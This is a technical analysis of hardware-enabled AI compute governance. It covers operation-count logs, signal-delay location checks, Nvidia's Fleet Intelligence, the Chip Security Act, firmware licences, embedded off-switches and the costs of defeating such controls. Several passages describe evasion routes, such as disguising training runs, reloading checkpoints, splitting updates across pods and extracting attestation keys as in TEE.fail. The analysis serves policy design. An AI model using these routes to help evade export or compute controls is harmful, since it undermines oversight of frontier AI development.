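**10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds**

One chip would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips would need about 289 days, and 100,000 would need 29 days. In the 10,000-chip case, each chip performs 10^22 operations, and its count would be the same if every chip had worked for a different customer. The regulator therefore has to add together the counts from only the chips that contributed to the same model.

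Developers could exploit this uncertainty. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a company with its own data centre claims to use 80% of its computing for inference and 20% for training, while using the whole site to work on one model. It could also describe successive stages of one training run as unrelated projects.

Their solution is to follow the data. Each interlock keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced the data it now holds:

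1. The operator turns each accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then turns it on again.
2. The interlock creates a new session number for its accelerator and sets the operation count to zero.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, its interlock attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips that are new to its own log. For a chip already in the log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

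The total behind any piece of data is the sum of the entries in the log. Separate entries are necessary because chips send results back and forth. Petrie and Aarne illustrate this with two chips, here called A and B:

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends the result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
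| B sends the result back | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

Both logs now correctly add up to 3,000. If each chip kept only a single total, B would send back 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips would be around 30 megabytes, which is small for AI accelerators that routinely send each other gigabytes. A full record of the computation would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 10 kilobytes a second per chip to describe every operation. For 100,000 chips working together, that is a gigabyte a second, which is too much for each chip to store.

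Data from outside the cluster creates a loophole. A developer could stop a run just before it reached a limit, save the half-trained model, and load it into a "new" run as ordinary input. To prevent this, the interlock records a hash of everything that comes in. An auditor could inspect the data and certify that people produced it. Alternatively, the developer might have to show that the hash existed some months earlier, for instance by having published it then.

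Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations and the required delay is three months. Reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne say at least 30, because they count ten restarts.) On 100,000 chips, the ten runs would take only 289 days, so the delay would nearly quadruple the total time. On 10,000 chips, the runs would take almost eight years and the waiting would add less than a third to that, so the delay hinders the largest developers most.

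Results from a chip without an interlock would also have to count as outside data. Developers who generate training answers on FPGAs or older GPUs would then have to explain those answers when they brought them into the controlled cluster. The interlock could record how much data came in, but not how many operations went into producing it.

The count would miss some work even within the cluster. If a chip generates trial answers and sends none of them on, the other chips never receive its latest total. The method also requires each interlock to have an accurate count of its own accelerator's work. Petrie and Aarne assume that performance counters, scans of the program code or power readings could supply this count, so the weaknesses of those measurements carry over to the total.

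### Location checks from signal delay

Export rules raise a simpler question, which is whether a chip is still in the country where its buyer said it would be. GPS is a poor way to find out, because its signals don't reach inside data centres and are easy to fake. Most proposals rely on signal delay instead. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures the time this takes. Because no signal travels faster than light:

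**greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 km away. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, so the limit over fibre is about 1,000 km. The true distance will usually be shorter, since cables take indirect routes and the chip needs time to sign.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Delaying it gains the owner little, because the regulator can treat a chip as suspect if its replies are too slow to rule out a forbidden location. The risk comes from regulators trying to locate chips more precisely. O'Gara and colleagues explain that some methods estimate distance from typical internet delays, which an owner with a private fibre line or a satellite link could beat to make a distant chip appear close. The 1,500 km limit still holds in that case,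 but the 1,000 km limit assumes that the owner has no route faster than fibre.

The safe limit is good enough in some places. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or mainland China. A data centre in northern Vietnam might be only 150 km from the Chinese border, so its chips would have to reply to a landmark next to it within one millisecond to show the same thing. With several landmarks, the regulator can narrow a chip's location to the area within range of all of them.

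Landmarks would cost little compared with the chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. Renting existing cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration did, may explain some of the difference. Even the highest figure is about $3 a year for each H100 and H200 delivered.

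Signal delay works only for chips that are switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and recommends following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections. Some secure data centres couldn't use the method because they have no internet connection. The method also identifies a chip by its private key, so an owner who extracted the key could respond from a different device in another location.

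The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location methods can be brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale. The second point is fair, since the public evidence consists mostly of small demonstrations. Its warning about easy spoofing mainly concerns methods in which the device reports its own location. A signed reply, timed so that the speed of light limits how far away the chip can be, doesn't depend on the owner's honesty in that way.

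### Fleet Intelligence

The largest known deployment of such checks is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and a cloud service collects the readings. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reported at its launch that it could show where GPUs were operating but could not disable them. It was also optional, so Jacobs expected it to do little against smuggling.

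Nvidia has since made the service less optional. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the service. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that these providers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips during Commerce Department audits.

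Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if all of them were H100s or H200s, they would be only about 2.5% of the H100s and H200s it has delivered. Companies with the least to hide are the most likely to enrol. Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

It is also unclear how much of the location evidence will come from the chip itself. The signed measurements Nvidia describes confirm that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but they don't include its location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or how it will check location in audits. The article adds that knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it,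 since a customer in another country can rent it remotely.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress would make some form of location check a legal duty. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House. Exporters of advanced AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism". A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website defines this broadly. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the examples include:

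- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- regular certifications from an American company that it still controls all the chips;
- location checks based on a signal to the chip and its reply.

The bill would also require companies to share credible information about diverted chips with the government. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a set area.

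The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, has opposed the bill. In July 2025, it and other industry groups called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026, it described the requirements as new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

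Timing is a bigger problem than feasibility. Transformer reported in 2025 that the bill allowed 180 days for implementation, which is far too short for a major change to a chip's architecture. A signal-based check may not need such a change, because Nvidia's recent GPUs already contain the necessary keys. IAPS has estimated that companies could introduce it in as little as six months, which would leave almost no margin.

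Signal-based checks also seem to be the cheapest option. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reached that conclusion in September 2026, according to Infobae. This is plausible because an inspector has to visit every site, while a landmark server can check thousands of chips. The government's costs would be small under any option. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the House bill to require the equivalent of ten extra full-time staff and cost $12 million over 2026–2031, excluding what chip companies and their customers would spend.

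The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet released or passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for the last half century.

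If the final text keeps the broad definition in the 2025 draft, the law may produce little attestation, because an exporter could comply through audits or certifications without its chips signing anything. Even a signal-based check would establish only where a chip is, and a regulator would still have to rely on the developer's own account of how much training it had done.

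## Limits and licences built into the chip

Attestation can show a regulator that an owner is breaking a rule, but the chip keeps working. Limits or licences built into the hardware could restrict the chip itself. Designers could leave out circuits needed for training, switch some of them off, or make the chip stop working unless a regulator regularly renews its permission. Most of the limits make large training runs slower and more expensive without preventing them. A licence could stop a chip completely, but it would block every other use along with training.

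### Leaving circuits out

Training and inference use mostly the same circuits, so it is hard to leave out only the ones for training. Inference needs just the first of the three matrix multiplications in training, but a programmable chip that can do one can do all three. Google built its TPU 8i for inference but says it can run various workloads.

A designer could go further and omit the 16- and 32-bit arithmetic that training normally uses. The owner could then build 16-bit multiplications out of 8-bit ones by splitting each number into a high half and a low half:

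**(256a + b) × (256c + d) = 65,536ac + 256(ad + bc) + bd**

A chip limited to 8-bit arithmetic can do a 16-bit multiplication with four 8-bit multiplications and some additions, so it would train at less than a quarter of its 8-bit speed. A typical GPU does 16-bit arithmetic at half its 8-bit speed, so the limit would slow training by a factor of two or somewhat more. Cutting the chip's memory would also make training harder without preventing it. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with one or two for inference, but an owner can spread a model over more chips.

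Fixing a model's weights in the silicon is much more restrictive. Taalas, a Toronto startup, turns both the weights and the path that data takes through the model into transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). TSMC made Taalas's first test chip, the HC1, on a 6 nm process. The HC1 can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a language model Meta released in 2024, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

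Nobody can train a new model on an HC1, but its owner can adjust the old one. The chip accepts low-rank adapters, which leave a weight matrix W as it is and add the product of two thin matrices:

**W′ = W + BA**

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The HC1 holds fine-tuned weights in rewritable memory, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*. A developer would normally train the adapter on a GPU and then load it. If the HC1's fixed circuits can do only the forward pass, training the adapter on the chip would be slow, because the owner would have to change the adapter slightly, run the model again, and see whether the error had fallen.

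A fixed-weight chip can also help train other models by generating text for them to learn from. According to The Kaitchup, the HC1 generates 17,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second for one user, or about 1.5 billion a day. Its text comes from a small 2024 model and is of limited use to a frontier developer, but text from a newer model built into a chip would be more useful. Servers that contain these chips may also be able to train models directly, because AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs, which support training (AMD, 2026).

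Fixing a model's weights in the chip would give a regulator a chance to check each new model at the foundry. Taalas changes only two masks for each model, and The Kaitchup reports that going from a previously unseen model to working cards takes about two months. Every new model therefore has to pass through a foundry, which could ask whether anyone had approved it, whereas owners of programmable chips can load a new model without telling anybody. The foundry's check would come after training, however, because a developer would commission a fixed-weight chip only for a model that it had already trained.

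A designer can also leave out some of the links between chips. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with the 2022 export rules, and its links ran at 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900 GB/s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### Switching functions off

Chip companies rarely design separate silicon for every product. They manufacture one design and disable parts of some chips, because those parts are faulty or because the company wants a cheaper model to sell. A fuse can record which parts to disable, and the chip's start-up circuits leave them inactive. A company can make an export version this way without new masks. Firmware can disable the same parts, but the maker can turn them back on by signing a new version.

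A chip maker can't disable training alone, because GPUs have no separate unit for it, but it can turn off cores, links or number formats. Nvidia's downgraded H20, for example, is rated at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 15% of the H100's speed. About 67,000 H20s would match the rated speed of 10,000 H100s.

A buyer with enough money can make up for slower chips by buying more of them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an estimate that over a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets. If they were all H20s, together they could do about as much arithmetic as 150,000 H100s.

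A limit set by fuses also can't be freely adjusted when the rules change. In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which it had previously allowed. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion and AMD $800 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In January 2026 the government made it easier to export the much faster H200 to China. A maker could respond to the 2025 change by blowing more fuses, if the chip had spare ones, but nobody could restore parts that fuses had already disabled when the rules loosened in 2026.

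Firmware would allow a seller to turn a chip's features off and back on. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that some firms already offer "operating licenses" through which they can deactivate certain chip features remotely. The buyer has to trust the seller not to misuse that power, and a regulator has to trust the seller not to restore the features.

### Limiting how many chips can work together

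A frontier training run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while many other uses need only a few. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed a limit based on this difference. In its "Fixed Set" design, as Ansari describes it, a chip can communicate at high speed only with a selected group of other chips, called a pod. Ansari also mentions a proposal from a BIS request for comment to keep traffic outside the pod below 1 GB/s.

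O'Gara and colleagues suggest using encrypted links to limit how many accelerators can connect. The chips in a pod could share keys that no other chip held, so no outside chip could join. CNAS would let the exporter update the limit as training methods change. The circuits that enforce the speed would then be fixed, but the pod size and permitted speed would be adjustable.

Fully isolating a pod would restrict it severely. At a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, a pod of 256 chips would need about 31 years to perform 10^26 operations. The owner's obvious response is to give each of several pods a copy of the same model and combine what the copies learn.

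Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and each update takes two bytes per parameter. Each pod then has to send 200 GB per update, which takes 200 seconds if the whole pod shares a 1 GB/s connection.

| How often the pods exchange updates | Computing time between exchanges | Exchange time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every 10-second step | 10 seconds | 200 seconds | 21 times |
| After every 100 steps | 1,000 seconds | 200 seconds | 1.2 times |

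Exchanging updates less often may make training less efficient, but researchers are improving the method. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The wording of the limit also matters, because if each of the 256 chips had its own 1 GB/s allowance, they could divide the update between them and send it in less than a second.

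Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training while still permitting other large scientific computing, and rates the chip-level version as speculative. The limit would also have to cover every route out of the chip, including the server's general-purpose bus and network card. Chips also fail, so a data centre would need permission to add replacements to a pod, or each failure would make the pod permanently smaller.

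Manufacturers may have a reason to develop such limits. In October 2023 BIS asked for hardware that could limit the training of large AI models and said it could exempt chips with that hardware from some export controls. An exemption could let Nvidia sell in markets that the rules now close to it, and those sales might be worth far more than the extra circuits cost.

### Licences in firmware

A licence makes the chip's operation depend on repeated permission. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version for chips that already have secure boot, rollback protection and a small amount of secure memory. The regulator signs a short file that names one chip and grants it a number of clock cycles. The chip uses it as follows:

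1. The chip completes secure boot and looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, has a higher number than any licence it has used before, and carries the regulator's signature.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports the problem and does no computing.
4. If one passes, the chip records the licence number and adds the granted cycles to its allowance.
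5. The allowance falls as the clock runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence covers 10^15 cycles, about a week for a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The licence uses cycles only to measure time, so it doesn't matter that they are a poor measure of how much training a chip has done. The licence works without an internet connection, because the owner can get the licence file elsewhere and carry it to the chip. The regulator doesn't need access to the chip or to anything running on it.

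The hardest part on existing chips is recording which licences have been used. If an owner could restore an earlier copy of the memory, they could reuse one licence indefinitely. Fuses would prevent this, but Petrie thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. With 100 bits, a chip that has to last five years can use one licence every 18 days. The chip also loses the rest of its current licence whenever the power goes off, so every restart would use another bit. Longer licences would not help with restarts, and they would give a smuggler more time before the chip stopped.

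In Petrie's alternative, the chip generates a random number each time it starts, and the regulator signs that number. The chip doesn't need to keep a record of old licences, because none of them will match the new number. The drawback is that an owner who restarts a chip has to wait for the regulator's reply before using the chip.

Rollback protection can't force an owner to install an update, but a regulator could fix this weakness by renewing licences only for chips whose attestation reports showed current firmware. Petrie and Aarne suggest also requiring that auditors have received evidence that the owner followed the agreed rules. Licences could then enforce a limit on training even if the licensing mechanism didn't measure training itself, though how well this worked would depend on the quality of the evidence.

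In RAND's version, according to Ansari, a GPU without a valid licence would fall back to 1% of its performance instead of turning off. RAND compares this with Intel On Demand, a product that lets customers pay to activate features already present in a processor. The slowed chip could still handle requests for a new licence and run basic tests. But 100,000 chips at 1% can do as much arithmetic as 1,000 chips at full speed, which could perform 10^26 operations in about eight years.

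Petrie estimated in April 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. This seemed easier than building Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, which had to recognise one kind of computation. Petrie infers that the H100 has the necessary features because Nvidia's documentation describes secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. The documentation does not give the amount of free secure memory.

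New chips could leave the factory with the licence firmware installed and older versions blocked. For chips already in use, Petrie suggests requiring the update for warranty coverage or for easier approval of future purchases. These incentives wouldn't persuade smugglers, who can't expect to receive either benefit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also proposes licences, along with chips that deactivate in unauthorised places. It accepts that firmware won't provide perfect security, and aims to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

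### Representative Foster's plan

In May 2025, Bill Foster, the co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, was preparing a bill that would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring location checks on chips, according to Reuters. From the beginning, he has also wanted to stop chips from booting without the proper export licence, which Tom's Hardware considered much harder to build than a location check.

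The Chip Security Act leaves out the licensing mechanism that Foster wants, which would make a chip stop working once someone had established that it was smuggled. He explained in a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, that the bill includes a study of additional mechanisms but doesn't require them. A draft that the House Rules Committee published in August 2025 would make exporters report tampering with a chip's security mechanism, but the report would not stop the chip.

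In November 2026 Foster announced that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. According to Infobae, advanced processors would need licences to operate, and each would have to verify its licence before connecting. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli report, says the chip would not run at all without an active licence. If the check happened only when a chip connected to a network, an owner could avoid it by keeping the cluster offline, but Petrie's firmware would halt even an offline chip once its allowance ran out.

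The plan goes well beyond what Nvidia has accepted. Nvidia's checks for overseas cloud companies cover only the identity and location of chips. A bill would have to specify how long licences last and whether chips already sold need them. Chips already sold could receive a licence only through a firmware update, which the people Foster most wants to stop would be the least likely to install.

### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

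A firmware licence depends on one security system, so an attacker who defeats that system controls the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to spread the decision over thousands of small "security blocks" in the accelerator's own circuits. Each block controls a little of the chip's ordinary work and needs its own permission. It goes through these steps:

1. **Start.** The block's allowance is zero when the power comes on, so its part of the chip doesn't work.
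2. **Challenge.** The block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to whoever authorises its use.
3. **Licence.** If the authoriser agrees, it signs each number with a private key and returns the signatures.
4. **Allowance.** The block checks the signature with a public key in its own circuits. If the signature is valid for the number it generated, it adds a set amount to its allowance.
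5. **Halt.** Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work.

The authoriser can turn the chip off by withholding permission, without sending it a signal. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably reach a stolen chip that is in a shielded room and has no internet connection. The design creates a new kind of outage for honest owners, because after a power cut every chip in the data centre would need new licences before it could do useful work. Licences that last several days would help with a lost connection, but not with a restart.

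**Essential logic inside the block.** Petrie puts a necessary piece of the chip's logic inside each block. If a block only sent an "allowed" signal to the rest of the chip, an attacker might bypass the block and supply the signal another way. In the simplest example, the block sends data packets left if the first bit of their address is 0 and right if it is 1. Removing the block also removes this routing, so the data no longer reaches its destination. Designers would have to check that no usable route through the chip avoids the blocks.

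Petrie fixes the public key in the circuit itself, through the masks, instead of writing it into fuses after manufacture. Nobody in a later factory can enter the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. A public key also isn't secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it from the chip. But nobody can replace the key if the matching private key leaks.

Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from a leak. If the keys are in the masks, each new key requires at least one new mask. This seems practical given Taalas's two-mask changes, but it adds a cost that fuses avoid. Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a private key, which would make theft harder without adding masks.

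**The silicon.** Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks on an 80-billion-transistor H100:

**10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%**

Petrie calls this the share of the chip's area, but it is the share of its transistors. The share of area could be larger, because memory cells are packed more tightly than most logic and the blocks need wiring to reach the circuits around them. Even if the blocks took up twice as much area per transistor as the rest of the chip, they would cover only about 1% of it. The harder job would be fitting thousands of blocks into a layout without slowing the paths that set the chip's speed.

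An old licence would work again if a block repeated an old random number. Petrie estimates the risk for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, using two licences a day for five years. That makes 3.65 trillion licences. The paper's total of 36 trillion would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit numbers, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier licence is about 10^-26 with the corrected total and 10^-25 with the paper's. If 10 billion blocks each tried a new number every second for five years, the chance of even one match would be about one in six million, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. These estimates all assume that the numbers are truly random.

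Petrie expects a chip to send out about 10 kilobytes for each round of licences. If each block sends a 16-byte number, that covers about 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes and receive about 640 kilobytes of signatures, at the usual 64 bytes each. Owners of isolated data centres may object to sending out random-looking data that they can't interpret. The authoriser would have to produce about 23,000 signatures a second to license 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each twice a day.

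The large number of blocks is the main defence against tampering. If an attacker can disable each block without damaging the chip with probability p, and needs to disable all n of them, then:

**chance of success = p^n**

With 10,000 blocks and a 99.9% chance of defeating each one, an attacker would succeed on about one chip in 22,000. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and the case for the design depends largely on that assumption. A mistake in the signature circuit would be present in every copy of the block, so an attacker could exploit it to defeat them all at once. An attacker might also need to defeat only most of the blocks, if the rest controlled parts of the chip that the workload didn't need.

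Petrie's answer is to mix several kinds of block on the same chip:

- **Without random numbers.** The block combines its own identity with a counter in antifuses. Daily licences over five years would use about 1,825 bits of the counter.
- **Without public keys.** The block and the authoriser share a secret key, which protects against quantum computers that could forge ordinary signatures. Petrie puts the encryption circuit at 20 square micrometres on a 40 nm process. That must be a mistake, because it is room for a few dozen gates and the circuit needs thousands.
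- **Without cryptography.** The block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence has to reveal 50 of them. After about 100 licences, an attacker would know up to half the bits. Petrie estimates that guessing the rest of a licence would then take a year, but it could take much less if the attacker could keep asking for a new challenge.

Each added kind of block adds design and verification costs, and the second and third kinds bring back secrets that someone must write into every chip and protect. Adding blocks also raises the chance that at least one fails: if each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a failure. Manufacturers already design GPUs to work with some faulty cores, but a chip that can work around broken blocks gives an attacker a reason to break them.

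The embedded off-switch is still a paper design. Petrie reports no prototype, and Ansari lists hardware off-switches among the mechanisms that still need research and development. It would also require a new generation of chips. Even then, it would control only whether a chip runs. Petrie suggests that future licences could also restrict a chip to particular model weights or approved workloads, but the blocks would then need a way to recognise those, which is much harder than checking a signature.

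### Which chips could carry each design

All the designs would suit GPUs and AI ASICs about equally well, but FPGAs and DSPs are more awkward.

| Design | GPU | AI ASIC | FPGA | DSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits left out | Slows training | Slows training, or prevents it if the weights are fixed | Owner can rebuild missing arithmetic | Slows training |
| Functions switched off | Yes | Yes | Only for hardwired blocks and links | Yes |
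| Cluster limit | Yes | Yes, if the designer agrees to restrict its own systems | In the fixed links | In the chip or card around it |
| Firmware licence | Possibly on existing chips | If it has secure boot and secure memory | In the fixed configuration logic | In the surrounding chip's firmware |
| Embedded off-switch | New design needed | New design needed | In the fixed wiring and hardwired blocks | New design needed, with fewer blocks |

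The owner of an FPGA could replace a licence check in the user's circuit as easily as a usage meter, but reprogramming the chip wouldn't remove a check in the fixed configuration logic. That logic could require a licence before loading any bitstream, and clear the chip when the allowance ran out. It would only need to count time, so it wouldn't have to analyse the circuit. A flash FPGA keeps its circuit without power, so its fixed logic would also have to block the circuit at each start unless the licence was still valid.

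Embedded off-switches would also have to be in the FPGA's fixed parts. An owner can do without the DSP blocks, but almost any large circuit needs the routing switches, so those would be a better place for the off-switches.

For a DSP core such as Hexagon, the surrounding chip could check the licence before loading the DSP's program. The core is much smaller than a data-centre GPU, so it has room for fewer security blocks and would lose some of the protection that comes from having many of them. Requiring a licence on every phone would also be out of proportion to the risk, but licensing would make more sense for data-centre accelerators that use the same kind of core.

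FPGA makers have a similar problem, because many of their customers don't work on AI. Those customers couldn't rely on a radar or a network switch that stopped whenever a licence expired. A regulator could limit the requirement to the largest FPGAs, but even those have many uses outside AI, and it would take tens of thousands of them to replace 10,000 GPUs.

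## What it takes to remove a control

To get rid of a control, an owner first has to find a method that works and then has to apply it to every chip. If finding the method costs F, applying it costs c per chip, and the owner has N chips, then:

**removal cost = F + N × c**

F covers skilled engineers, laboratory time and the chips they ruin while experimenting, and it stays the same however many chips the owner has. The cost per chip, c, depends on the weakness the engineers find. If they can exploit it with a program, c is close to zero, because anyone can copy a program. If somebody has to open each server and work on the chip inside, c includes labour, equipment and failed attempts.

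### Freeing 10,000 chips

Suppose F is $10 million and the owner has 10,000 H100s worth $25,000 each, or $250 million in total. The values of c below are also assumptions.

| Work on each chip | c | Total | Per chip | Share of the chip's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install a program | $10 | $10.1 million | $1,010 | 4% |
| Rework the circuit board | $2,000 | $30 million | $3,000 | 12% |
| Edit circuits inside the chip | $50,000 | $510 million | $51,000 | 204% |

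A high fixed cost, F, does little to stop a large owner. Raising F from $10 million to $100 million would add $9,000 per chip to the cost of removing the control from 10,000 chips, but only $90 per chip for a million chips. Whoever finds a method can also sell it, so several smaller owners can share F.

The most an owner would pay to remove a control is the cost of getting the same computing power some other way, and the chip's price is only a rough guide to that limit. Four Cambricon Siyuan 590s, which roughly match one H100, cost about $34,000. On the earlier estimates, enough FPGAs to replace one GPU would cost between $39,000 and $148,000. An owner who could buy Siyuan 590s would therefore not spend $51,000 on removing the control from an H100, but an owner with no such alternative might.

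Physical work also destroys some chips. If a share s of attempts succeed and the rest ruin the chip, then each freed chip costs, on top of its original price P:

**(P + c) / s − P**

Reworking a board at $2,000 an attempt would cost $8,750 for each chip freed of its control if 80% of attempts succeeded, and $29,000 if 50% did. Time is also a limit, because at ten hours a chip, ten machines running day and night would need almost 14 months to rework 10,000 chips.

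The cost of removing a control depends largely on the layer that holds it. The cost is close to zero if the control is in a driver, an unlocked FPGA's bitstream, or firmware that has a flaw or whose signing key has been stolen. Exploiting a boot ROM flaw, like those found in Apple and Qualcomm chips, costs more because it requires access to each device. Removing a circuit costs the most, unless the circuit contains a mistake that a program can exploit.

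### Nvidia's hash-rate limiter

In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming GPUs that recognised Ethereum mining, a type of cryptocurrency computation, and slowed it. Nvidia wanted more cards to reach gamers instead of miners, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.

Nvidia defeated the first version of its mining limit itself by accidentally releasing drivers without it, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Nvidia then introduced a stronger version. By August 2021 NiceHash, a mining-software company, had restored the limited cards to 70% of their normal mining speed, and in May 2022 it reached 100% on all but two models. Those two had a revised limiter, and NiceHash got them to 90% later that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

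Owners only had to download NiceHash's program, so c was almost zero. If NiceHash had spent $5 million and 500,000 owners had used the program, the work would have cost $10 a card. Some miners didn't need a full unlock. Another program used the blocked 30% of a card's capacity to mine a second currency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*.

A limit on AI training would be harder to enforce than the limit on Ethereum mining if it also had to recognise the workload by how it behaves, because developers can rewrite their training code whenever they like, while Ethereum mining followed one published algorithm. The accidental driver release also shows that a limit can depend on software even when the manufacturer sells it as a hardware feature.

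The case is weaker evidence against licences, because a licence check verifies a signature and doesn't have to recognise the workload. Miners also risked little by using the program, while an AI company caught doing the same could face penalties or lose access to new chips. The limiter also limited some mining for a year, and a delay that long would be useful in a control on chips that stay at the frontier for only a few years.

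### The attestation failures of 2025

Physical work can be cheap. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed a weakness called TEE.fail in the trusted execution environments of current Intel and AMD server processors. Someone with physical access could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the secret keys that sign attestation reports, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. The weakness also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because their confidential computing relies on the trusted execution environment of the server's main processor.

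*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and reports that the researchers produced a false report that passed at Intel's highest trust level. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 processors would take 2,500 hours. At $100 an hour, c would be $25, a thousandth of the price of an H100.

An owner might not need to treat all 10,000 processors. If a regulator accepts a report from any genuine processor, the owner can use one stolen key to sign false reports for many machines. But if the regulator keeps a register and expects a separate report from each processor, the owner has to extract a key from each one.

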